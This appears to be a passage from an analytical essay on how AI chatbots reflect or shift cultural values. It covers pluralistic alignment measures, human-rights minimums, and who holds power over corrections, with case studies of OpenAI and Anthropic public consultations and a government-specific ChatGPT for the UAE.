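To find out whether the model or its users changed, researchers need a record of people's values made without the chatbot. The World Values Survey's seventh wave is a good starting point because most of its interviews took place before ChatGPT's release. Interviewers can put the same questions to new samples face to face, so that no chatbot helps with the answers. Each new model should answer them too. Researchers would then place people and models on axes fixed by the earlier survey, because recalculating the average human answer each time would partly hide any drift that all countries shared.

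This would show whose values changed, but not why. Values were changing in many countries before chatbots existed, and heavy users differ from their neighbours in other ways. A randomized trial could isolate the model's effect. As Qiu and colleagues suggest, researchers without access to a company's systems could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. For a year, some Jordanian volunteers would get the default replies, others would get replies that Jordanians had adapted to local norms, and a third group would agree not to use a chatbot.

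Afterwards, everyone would use the same version. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) outlines this kind of test for people searching for solutions. Any difference between groups that remains after the switch must come from their earlier exposure. Interviewers would ask the values questions before the trial, at the end of the year and again a year later. They would also have every group write a letter by hand and rate the same replies to messages about grief, marriage and work. The ratings are the most direct test, because developers train models on such ratings. If the group that had used the default rated secular replies higher than the other two groups did, deployment data from Jordan would already contain the model's influence.

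Such a trial gets harder to run every year, because people who have never used a chatbot are becoming scarce and increasingly unlike everyone else.

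## What values a corrected model should have

Even if such a trial found that the chatbot had left Jordanians' ratings untouched, the developer would still have to decide what to do with them. Sarvam-M, for example, almost always rejected military rule, while 53% of the Indians surveyed called it good. That mismatch is a fault if the model should reflect Indian opinion, but not if it should defend elected government. If the model should help people think the question through, we can't judge it from these figures, because the test allowed only one answer at a time.

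In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues define three ways a model can serve people who disagree: present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a stated perspective on request, or match a population's distribution of answers. They warn that a single model may not be able to do all three, so a change that corrects a model under one definition can damage it under another.

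### Presenting the range of reasonable answers

The first form is Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the political science term for the ideas a public considers acceptable. A model has it if its reply to a question contains every reasonable answer and no unreasonable ones. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may add other limits, such as safety.

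On military rule, the reply might explain that some people trust the army to end corruption, others would accept army rule only in a short emergency, and others reject it because nobody can vote generals out. But which views count as reasonable depends on the population. In India, support is 53%, which is easily enough to make the first view reasonable. In the United States, support is 17%, and whether that is enough is a matter of judgment.

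Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works on the subject and recommend testing this form with two measures:

coverage = human-supported views in the reply / all human-supported views

validity = human-supported views in the reply / all views in the reply

A model could get full coverage by listing every opinion imaginable, including some that nobody holds, but its validity would then be low.

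*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. The researchers recruited 1,208 people to represent the US population and gave each three of 60 contested questions. Participants wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' replies represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. The researchers used the votes to group participants by viewpoint, and counted a reply as covering a viewpoint if the people who held it rated the reply at least 4 on average.

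For example, they found six viewpoints on gun control, so a reply that satisfied two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. The eight models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 0.39 over all the questions. Even all eight models' replies combined would have scored only 0.69. When the researchers weighted viewpoints by how many people held them, seven of the eight models scored lower than a reply that satisfied only the largest group would have. That partly reflects the strict threshold, since people who share a view don't always agree on whether a reply represents it.

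Covering many views is also different from appearing neutral. On the 15 political questions, models with better coverage tended to look more slanted to a separate set of raters. The correlation was moderate (−0.41) and based on only seven models. A plausible explanation is that bland centrist replies offend few people but leave out most of what they think.

Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* that models present a narrower range of views once a user reveals her own. If the widow in Amman says she thinks she should wait before going back to work, the model may tell her less about the alternatives.

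Developers can train for this form directly, and *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to do so with a single small model. But Wu and Bodhwani found that none of the work that met their criteria tested coverage separately by country or by group within a country. So we don't know whether any model's range of answers includes those Jordanians consider reasonable.

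### Adopting a stated perspective

A model is steerably pluralistic if it can answer a question faithfully from a given perspective, which can be a value, a school of thought or the outlook of a group. For example, a user could ask for the case a retired Indian officer might make for military rule, or the case a constitutional lawyer might make against it, and the model should do both well. If the user names no perspective, steerable pluralism doesn't determine how the model should answer.

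A changed answer is not enough to pass, because the model may have switched to a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani suggest comparing both answers with evidence from the people concerned:

gain = distance(default answers, people's answers) − distance(steered answers, people's answers)

In Tao and colleagues' audit, naming Jordan gave GPT-4o a gain of 3.74 map units, while naming Finland gave it −2.23.

*VALUEFLOW* (2026) reports that Phi-4 and Claude 4 were among the hardest models to steer towards or away from a value, while GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 responded to steering more consistently.

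Training can also damage this ability. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas, always rewarding one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side by default on nearly all new questions. With further training, they also got worse at answering from the other side when told to, even on work and family, which the training had left out. In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested perspective. Extra training on distinguishing the two sides' answers restored much of the lost ability and left the default mostly unchanged.

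The effect may be weaker in commercial models because they learn from many kinds of data at once. Still, a developer who corrected a model's American lean by training it only on Jordan's majority view could make it worse for Jordanians who disagree with that view, even when they tell the model they disagree.

### Matching a population's answers

Distributional pluralism means that the model is as likely to give each answer as a member of some chosen population is. One measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance:

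distance = ½ × Σ |model's share of answer *y* − people's share of answer *y*|, summed over all answers

The distance between a model and a population is the proportion of the model's answers that would have to change to match the population's. On military rule, Sarvam-M's distance is about 0.81 from Indians and 0.35 from Americans.

A model that matched the Indian survey exactly would call military rule good 53 times in 100, call it bad 28 times and decline to answer 19 times. A researcher simulating an opinion poll needs this spread of answers. But a student in Delhi who asks once would get only one answer, with a 53% chance of hearing that military rule is good.

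The distance can also be small even when the model leaves out an answer. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and the model splits 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one in ten people give.

Fine-tuning can bring a model's answers closer to the public's. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model on the full spread of Americans' answers to political survey questions. On questions the model hadn't seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, on a measure that also counts how far apart the answer options are. The improvement carried over to other topics only where opinions on them were related to opinions on the training topics. Jo trained a second model on answers from a game show,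 and it lost some of its ability to write creatively.

Standard post-training usually has the opposite effect. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after post-training. Gemma 7B's distance from American opinion grew from 0.36 to 0.52, and its distance from Japanese opinion grew from 0.33 to 0.51. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that both post-training and fine-tuning on surveys erase differences between countries, which fits the flattening that Zhang, Xu and Zhang found.

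Whether this counts as a loss depends on the aim. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that trained models' answers vary less partly because each is longer and combines points that the untrained model would have spread over several replies. The student in Delhi may be better off with one such answer than with one of the untrained model's replies picked at random. But *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) compared book reviews by models and by people, and found that even models that covered nearly the whole range of opinions gave the rarer ones too little space.

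The earlier audits therefore support different verdicts on the same model, depending on the aim. If a model should be able to adopt a Jordanian outlook when asked, GPT-4o nearly could in 2024. If it should match Jordanians without being asked, GPT-4o was about as far from doing so as any model in that audit. A third possible aim is to show Jordanians the range of views they take seriously, and nobody has measured whether GPT-4o does this.

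More elaborate methods don't always help either. *VITAL* (2025) tested all three forms of pluralism on health questions and found that plain prompting did better than a system designed for pluralism.

### The case for a common minimum

Matching opinion has consequences that few developers would accept. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) points out that in the World Values Survey, 91% of New Zealanders said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, but only 23% of people in Tajikistan did. A model that matched opinion in Tajikistan would tell most people who asked that a man can be justified in beating his wife. Presenting the range of views doesn't avoid the problem, because a view with that much support would count as reasonable unless the developer had another reason to exclude it.

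A common minimum of protections would provide that ground. The model would uphold them everywhere, regardless of local opinion. Human rights charters are the obvious source, because governments on every continent have signed them.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether models with less Western values are more likely to breach such a minimum. They put the survey's questions to five models and compared the answers with those of people in each country. GPT-3.5 was the most Western overall. BLOOM, an open model trained on 46 languages, was the least Western, followed by Qwen. They then measured how many of each model's answers violated at least one article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters.

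| Charter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| ASEAN Declaration (Southeast Asia) | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Arab Charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 12.3% |
| African Charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.6% | 15.2% |

They conclude that the less Western models gave more culturally varied answers but were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. Those figures are percentage points, and they fit only a comparison with GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. GPT-3.5 was slightly more Western than GPT-4, yet Qwen's violation rate was only 0.1 points higher than GPT-3.5's, and BLOOM's was 1.7 points higher. Under all three regional charters, BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5. The models also differ in age, size and safety training, any of which could explain GPT-4's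 lower violation rate.

### How the study judged violations

GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judged the answers, and an answer counted as a violation if at least two of them classified it as one. All three were among the five models being tested, so they helped to mark their own answers. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand against the Universal Declaration and consulted an expert where they disagreed. The judges' verdicts matched the final human ones 91% of the time. The 9% error rate is larger than the gap between the models, and most of the errors came in cases where the two researchers had also disagreed. In one such case, they disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is a personal preference.

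Some of the violations are worrying. BLOOM and Llama 3 agreed that a man who can't father children is not a real man. But the more Western models gave similar answers. GPT-3.5, like BLOOM, agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is.

Other violations are scoring mistakes. One question asked how often the authorities in "this country" prevent opposition candidates from running. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges called this a violation of political rights. But the answer describes an abuse without approving of it. Under this scoring, a model that denied the abuse would have scored better than one that reported it accurately.

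The study gives good reason to check a culturally adapted model for discriminatory answers, but it is weak evidence that adaptation makes them more likely.

### The choice of charter

One objection is that a charter also reflects the societies that wrote it. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, it had 58 member states, and most of Africa was under colonial rule. Zhou and colleagues answer that later regional charters share its core principles, such as dignity and equality. They also note that the African Charter gives more weight to group rights, and that the ASEAN and Arab documents emphasize state sovereignty and local values.

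These differences affect how the models rank. GPT-4 did best under every charter, but BLOOM ranked last under the Universal Declaration and second under the Arab and African charters. A developer comparing BLOOM with GPT-3.5 could make either one rank higher by choosing the charter.

Even with one charter, somebody has to decide which rights give way when they conflict with each other or with public safety. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right from the Universal Declaration, translated them into other languages and gave them to eleven models. Every model accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than limits on civil and political rights, such as a fair trial. Someone who puts schools and food first would call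 that a Western ranking, although the Declaration includes both kinds of right.

The models' limits also varied by language, so they don't provide a common minimum of protection. On a scale from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it), GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Most of the models were more permissive in Chinese and Hindi than in English. The scores are rough, since a language model assigned them and two human raters gave identical scores to only 56% of a sample.

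A firm minimum also conflicts with steerability. When Samway and colleagues told Gemma 3 to speak as a staunch defender of government authority, its score rose from 2.27 to nearly 5, meaning it endorsed almost every restriction. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4, so it protected rights better but was worse at adopting the perspective it was given.

A short list of protections, such as those against torture, slavery and domestic violence, would avoid some of these disputes but answer fewer questions. It would not settle whether the widow should go back to work after a month, so the model would still need another way to advise her.

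### The case against national averages

In Tajikistan, 23% of people reject wife-beating outright. They are as Tajik as everyone else, and a model that gives the country's typical answer fails them. Most studies of cultural fit still use a country's average as the target.

A model can match that average and still be wrong about every group in the country. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a country with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other favour a policy. A model that swaps the two figures will still correctly estimate national support at 50%, but its estimate for each group will be off by 60 points. If the groups were religious and secular Jordanians, an audit of Jordan as a whole would miss the error.

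Models also make people within a country look more alike than they are. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models' answers cluster much more tightly than those of real populations. Some researchers now test for such errors. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with individual Europeans by social background as well as nationality, and *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) separates countries with one main ethnic group from more mixed ones. A survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues suggests that on everyday requests people may differ more within countries than between them.

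Finally, a user may not want her country's typical view, even if the model gets it right. The widow already knows what her in-laws think, and she may be asking a chatbot because everyone around her gives the same answer. A user who mentions living in Jordan may only want prices in dinars.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested how four models use information about a person's country by asking them 101 survey questions in several ways. When GPT-5.4 had to predict how a person from a country would answer, its distance from that country's real answers fell from 0.343 to 0.270. When the prompt mentioned only that the user came from there, the distance fell only to 0.336. Two of the other three models also did best when predicting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well either way. All four still had difficulty with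 questions about democracy and trust in institutions.

Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether a model's answer should depend on the user's country. GPT-5.4's 0.336 is a failure if it should, but close to ideal if it shouldn't, because the model can report the opinion of a user's country without assuming that the user shares it.

### The need for some default

A model still needs a default even if it doesn't follow the national average. When someone writes only "I'm struggling with a loss", the model has to reply somehow. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite research arguing that true political neutrality is impossible. Even a list of views puts one first, and answering a clarifying question takes some effort from a person who may have little to spare.

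National patterns are also informative. If a model knows only a user's country, it will guess burial customs there more accurately from national data than from a world average. *Measuring the Machine* accepts that national data have limits, especially in divided countries, but defends broad tendencies such as American individualism as statistically sound. It adds that models must represent minorities.

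Dierking and colleagues offer a sensible compromise, which is to accept a narrow default as an "overridable starting point" that gives way once the user's values become clear. On this view, a default should fit many people, do little harm to the rest, and be easy to change. A reply that mentions both the widow's wishes and her family's gives a traditional user one unnecessary sentence, but a reply that assumes her brothers-in-law will decide could lead a less traditional user to lose her job.

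### Respecting, describing and endorsing a norm

Much of the conflict between cultural fit and human rights comes from treating describing, respecting and endorsing a norm as the same thing. Describing a norm means reporting who follows it, how widely and why. Respecting it means taking it into account when helping someone who lives by it, without mocking it or trying to talk her out of it. Endorsing it means presenting it as right or pressing someone to follow it.

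For example, a model describes the norm of the widow's waiting period if it explains how long the period lasts and who observes it. It respects the norm if it helps a widow who observes the period arrange her affairs from home. It endorses the norm if it tells a widow who doesn't observe the period that she should.

On military rule, the model can report that 53% of Indians in one survey favoured it and can discuss the idea seriously with a supporter, without recommending a coup. Wife-beating is different because, although the model can describe local attitudes to an aid worker in Tajikistan who may need an accurate account, a common minimum would forbid it to help a husband act on them. The minimum therefore limits what a model may respect or endorse, but not what it may describe.

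Survey tests blur these distinctions. Zhou and colleagues had each model complete a sentence ending "my answer would be", which turns every reply into an endorsement, including the one about opposition candidates. Wedgwood and colleagues' prediction prompts call for a description instead, and most of the models matched the survey better when given these prompts.

These distinctions are less clear in practice. A true description can put pressure on someone. If the widow asks for help with a job application and the model replies that most Jordanians would expect her to wait, the reply favors waiting. A model that acts for people also can't always only describe norms. If her brother-in-law asks it to write to her employer and turn down the job on her behalf, writing the letter puts the norm into effect, whatever caveats the model adds. Didenko and colleagues found that models choose differently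 when they act for a user than when they judge someone else's conduct, so researchers need to test both.

### What evidence can settle

Researchers could repeat Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study in Jordan to find out whether religious and secular people both recognize their views in a model's replies. They could measure how much a user has to say before the model drops its default, and check whether the model is as accurate about each group as about the nation and whether a protection that holds in English also holds in Arabic. They could also ask people which default they would accept for a neighbour who disagrees with them, which may get more agreement than asking which values are best.

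A developer cannot learn from results of this kind whether 17% support is enough to make military rule a reasonable option, whether the right to education matters more than free speech, or whether the widow's wishes count for more than her family's. Facts can still change people's minds about such questions. Someone who wants models to match public opinion may reconsider after seeing the figure from Tajikistan, but only because she already thinks wife-beating is wrong.

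The order of the work matters because a developer that chooses its aim after seeing the results can nearly always find a definition under which the new model has improved. GPT-4o's scores for Jordan, for example, would have allowed a developer to report either success or failure, depending on the definition.

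## Who decides on the correction

The developer has usually chosen the definition of success, and that choice in effect decides whether the widow in Amman gets a different reply. Companies have begun to consult the public, and governments have begun to ask for their own versions. Neither necessarily gives the widow any power, because people can answer a company's questions for years without being able to change anything.

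### Six separate powers

Suppose a company invites Jordanians to help correct how its chatbot responds to grief. Their influence depends on who controls six things:

- **Choosing the prompts.** If no prompt mentions a death, nobody can object to the replies about mourning.
- **Writing the candidate responses.** People can rank only what they see, and a model left to itself rarely offers a traditional reply.
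- **Selecting participants.** A panel of English-reading professionals in Amman would give different answers from a panel that included widows in small towns.
- **Pooling their views.** The same rankings can produce different winners depending on whether the company averages them, follows the majority or reports each group separately.
- **Vetoing changes.** Someone can accept or reject whatever the panel proposes.
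- **Hearing complaints.** After release, someone has to receive objections and be able to order a repair.

The company can give away most of these and still keep control. If Jordanians write the prompts and the replies but the company may reject the result, they are advisers. If they have a veto but never see how the model answers the widow, they won't know when to use it.

### OpenAI's 2025 consultation

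OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to collect people's preferences and use them to rewrite the Model Spec, the company's public rules for its models. About 1,000 people took part. They lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50, including Egypt, Lebanon and Syria. About a third lived in the United States, roughly eight times the country's share of the world's population. The others lived in places such as Mexico, South Africa, Chile, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

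Participants didn't read the Spec. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, which OpenAI had picked because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. OpenAI generated three candidate responses to each prompt to cover a range of realistic opinions, and GPT-4o supplied a fourth. Participants ranked the four responses, explained their ranking, scored the responses against criteria OpenAI had written, and added criteria of their own.

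Participants therefore saw a wider range of replies than ordinary sampling would have produced. But models still wrote every reply, so participants could add a missing idea only in their own explanations and criteria.

To compare these rankings with its rules, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

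The 80% is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would have scored 50% if OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of replies, as is common with rankings. GPT-5 Thinking was also trained on human preferences, so its agreement with participants may partly reflect that training rather than what the Spec required. OpenAI acknowledges this and adds that a different model might interpret the same rules differently.

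An average can also hide large differences between countries. If the American third of participants had agreed 90% of the time and everyone else 75%, the average would still be 80%. Twenty participants from one country who agreed half the time would lower an 80% average by just 0.6 points. OpenAI published the responses, so other researchers can look for such differences, but most countries had too few participants for precise estimates.

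### From rankings to rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the responses into proposals. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for cases where participants and the ranking model disagreed, suggested new wording for the Spec, and kept the wording that reduced the disagreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a reasoning model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated process missed, including how participants would want a model to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read the explanations of a million people.

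Both versions looked for preferences that participants shared. This excludes most cultural corrections before anyone can veto them. If Kenyans want one reply and the Dutch want the opposite, neither preference is shared, so neither becomes a proposal. OpenAI accepts that some disagreements reveal cultural divides that no single default can satisfy, and suggests future work could define several defaults.

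Internal reviewers then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and dangers that nobody could see in a single conversation, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI was less likely to change rules that stood higher in the Spec's hierarchy. Two summaries of the exercise, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), give matching accounts of what happened to three of the proposals.

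| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State clearly that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, party or politician | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Rejected | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It matched OpenAI's earlier intentions but needed more research and safeguards |

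The adopted wording kept an existing ban on content that exploits the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. All three proposals concern one worldwide rule. None would make the model answer differently in Stockholm and Amman, or help it detect when its answers should differ.

OpenAI did not check its final proposals with the participants, and it concedes that the proposals may not match what the participants meant. It could easily have tested this by sending them the wording and asking whether it was what they wanted.

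OpenAI's veto has a reasonable defence. Participants judged individual replies without having to weigh, for example, access to erotica against children's safety. OpenAI has to answer for the consequences, while 1,000 paid or volunteer reviewers have no mandate from anyone else. The company also published the data and admitted that so much automation might weaken the exercise's legitimacy. The objection is that OpenAI held all six powers and was free to ignore the information participants supplied.

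### What the October 2026 rules kept

OpenAI has since revised the Spec. The version announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* is organized around five values, including care and faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it still includes the instruction to approach questions objectively by default, one of the principles participants had agreed on most.

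The revision also left the distribution of authority largely intact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command essentially the same. Root-level instructions, which rank highest, still come only from the Spec, which OpenAI writes. Users can explicitly override the lower, user-level rules, and context alone can override the weakest defaults. A Jordanian user can therefore change a good deal about her own conversations, but she has no say in how the model behaves by default for her neighbours.

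The red lines in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec include a commitment that "humanity should be in control" of how people use AI and shape its behaviour (OpenAI, 2025). *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents public consultation as one way to honour that commitment. But neither the red lines nor the consultation gives anyone outside OpenAI a way to enforce it.

The revision also tells models to follow relevant social norms by default and to use earlier conversations and other context to work out what a person wants, which could help the widow. If she has mentioned that she is observing her waiting period, the next reply should take it into account. But the model still has to determine whose norms are relevant when she and her in-laws disagree. It also has to follow the rule on objectivity, which lets users ask for a particular perspective but says the model shouldn't infer one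 from what they seem to want to hear. OpenAI's staff draw the line between using context and inferring a perspective when they write examples and train the model.

OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so a participant could get her wording adopted and notice no difference when she uses ChatGPT.

### Anthropic's consultation

Anthropic gave participants more control over the agenda in an earlier experiment, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). With the Collective Intelligence Project, it recruited about 1,000 Americans and asked them what principles an AI system should follow. They used Polis, an online tool for voting on short statements and adding new ones, and contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

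Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in its existing constitution. Anthropic then trained one small model on each version. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

This public consultation also led to one traceable change in a commercial model's constitution. Anthropic later added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3 and credited the consultation for it.

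Participants wrote the statements, so they could raise subjects the company had overlooked. However, Anthropic's staff removed some statements, merged similar ones and rewrote the rest for use in training, so they still had a good deal of influence over the result. All the participants were American. The same procedure in Jordan might produce a principle about mourning, but selecting statements with broad support would again disadvantage Jordanians who disagree with the majority.

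### A ChatGPT for the UAE government

A government can demand more than a panel can. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, Semafor, February 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI company, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI officials said it was for the government's own use. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

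This is one unnamed person's account of what the UAE wanted while the two sides were still settling the details. It doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. But the UAE has more ways to press its case than any group of users, because it is a customer, a lawmaker and, through MGX, an investor. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, and OpenAI was looking for another $50 billion when Albergotti wrote. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser.

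Retraining a whole model for a national version would cost too much, so OpenAI adds post-training to an existing one, for example to bring out a dialect that was already in the pretraining data. This could cause the side effects of narrow fine-tuning. The Polish model Bielik, for instance, tended to change its answers for every country after being trained on one country.

UAE residents can still use the global ChatGPT. OpenAI plans to adapt it to local law and to tell users when a legal restriction affects a reply. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where ChatGPT might tell someone asking about gay rights that the request breaks the law.

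### OpenAI's localization policy

OpenAI published its policy on localization on the day Semafor's report appeared. Some of its limits apply to every deployment, including those for governments. OpenAI says it will not let its models enable persecution or mass surveillance, or be used to erode participation in civic life. It makes further promises about products that it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT:

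- Localization may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts.
- If the law requires an omission, the reply must say what type of information is missing and why.
- The reply must also identify any information that OpenAI has added.

If applied strictly, these promises would rule out much of what Semafor's source described. The chatbot could answer a question about political prisoners in Emirati Arabic, with a notice that something had been removed to comply with the law, but it could not present the remaining facts in a way that favoured the monarchy.

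It is less clear that OpenAI's promises apply to the UAE project. OpenAI makes them for consumer products, and it described the Emirati version as a tool for the government. The October 2026 Spec also lets a developer explicitly tell a model to take a particular perspective, so a ministry that builds a service on OpenAI's models could do this. The red line on civic participation would still apply, but OpenAI would decide whether a slanted answer had crossed it.

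Disclosure also has a technical weakness. A system can record each passage a filter deletes and notify the user, but fine-tuning can make a model less likely to bring up a subject in the first place, which leaves no deletion to report. OpenAI could keep a promise to disclose every removal and still release a model that seldom mentions the political opposition.

The policy also gives little guidance on values, where cultural narrowness matters most. It protects facts but says that localized AI should reflect "cultural norms and values". Two localized versions could give the widow the same facts about Jordanian employment law, yet one could encourage her to take the job and the other to obey her brothers-in-law. OpenAI would have to decide whether this counts as a difference in tone.

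Outsiders with access to both versions could test part of this. They would put the same questions to each in the same dialect, list the facts in the answers, and check whether every omission came with a notice. They would also count how often sensitive subjects came up unprompted in each version's answers, because that could reveal changes that a list of deletions would miss.

### What has happened since

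Abu Dhabi and OpenAI expanded their relationship in early November 2026, when the emirate's crown prince met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the two sides signed a series of agreements, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* lists four agreements, on government services, energy, investment and education. The emirate also began a pilot in which AI helps check food imports against the regulations, while officials make the final decision. A senior official said the partnership had begun early in the year (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*).

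These agreements will give OpenAI's models a larger role in Abu Dhabi's government and schools, but they don't show whether civil servants are using the version Semafor described or how it answers political questions.

The case for giving governments this power is that they, unlike OpenAI, make the law in their countries. A government may reasonably want software in its own offices to explain its own policy, as it expects its press officers to. A state that can't build a leading model may otherwise have to accept whatever a company in San Francisco chooses.

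The main objection is that a government's values may not be its people's. The UAE's rulers don't stand for election, and nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, most of them from South Asia and other Arab countries. A Pakistani widow in Sharjah could end up using a chatbot adapted to the views of a government that doesn't claim to represent her. The risk is greater in schools and public offices than in a consumer app, because people there may have no other version to use.

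### Estonia and China

Estonia is a milder case. OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students there that incorporates the country's curricula and teaching methods. The government is elected, the purpose is narrow, and the curriculum is public, so parents can dispute it. If the chatbot teaches something that isn't in the curriculum, a teacher can point that out.

Even so, a national curriculum reflects decisions that some people oppose. About a fifth of Estonia's population is ethnically Russian, and families may disagree about how to teach the Soviet period. Elections and public documents give opponents ways to object that a private agreement would not, but the majority can still outvote them. OpenAI also keeps control of the underlying model.

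China's government has gone much further. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, generative AI services for the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that threatens state power. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The state can therefore block these services before release, and OpenAI doesn't offer a global version in China as an alternative.

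Yet this power has not made Chinese models resemble Chinese people. DeepSeek's models and a small Qwen model matched Chinese survey answers poorly. A government can stop a chatbot from discussing a banned subject without teaching it how a family in Chengdu talks about a death, and a state may care much more about political control than about cultural correction.

### Local workers and foreign guidelines

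Hiring people from poorer countries to rate a model's replies may not give them a share of power, even if it appears to. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, shows why. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on the work of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of those who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

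OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines that these contractors followed and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They had also chosen contractors partly for how closely their judgments on test questions matched the researchers' own. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model was aligned to the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'.

This complicates Tao and colleagues' suspicion that raters' own values made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular than GPT-3. The Philippines and Bangladesh are among the more religious countries in the World Values Survey, so if the later raters came from similar places, their personal beliefs are unlikely to have made the model more secular. The guidelines, the choice of raters or the subjects of the prompts might have done so instead. We can't tell which, because OpenAI hasn't said who rated the later model and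 the survey of InstructGPT's raters was tiny.

Giving all raters the same guidelines makes good practical sense. Even with instructions, the contractors agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons, and they would probably have agreed less without them. A reward model learns poorly from ratings that follow no consistent standard. Guidelines also protect users from a rater's prejudices. But when a rater in Dhaka marks a reply as instructed, she is contributing labour, and her country's presence in the data is little evidence that the data reflects its values.

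Researchers could measure how much the company's guidelines affect ratings by asking people in Dhaka to rate the same replies twice, first under those guidelines and then under guidelines a local group wrote. Rankings that barely changed would reflect the raters' own judgment. If the rankings changed a great deal, hiring more Bangladeshis to rate under the company's guidelines would do little to correct the model.

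### Data that communities own

Some communities have kept control of the data itself. Te Hiku Media is a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five Māori tribes. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading phrases aloud, and collected more than 300 hours of speech within ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognition. Its licence lets others use the data only in ways that benefit Māori, and Te Hiku turned down companies that wanted to buy it.

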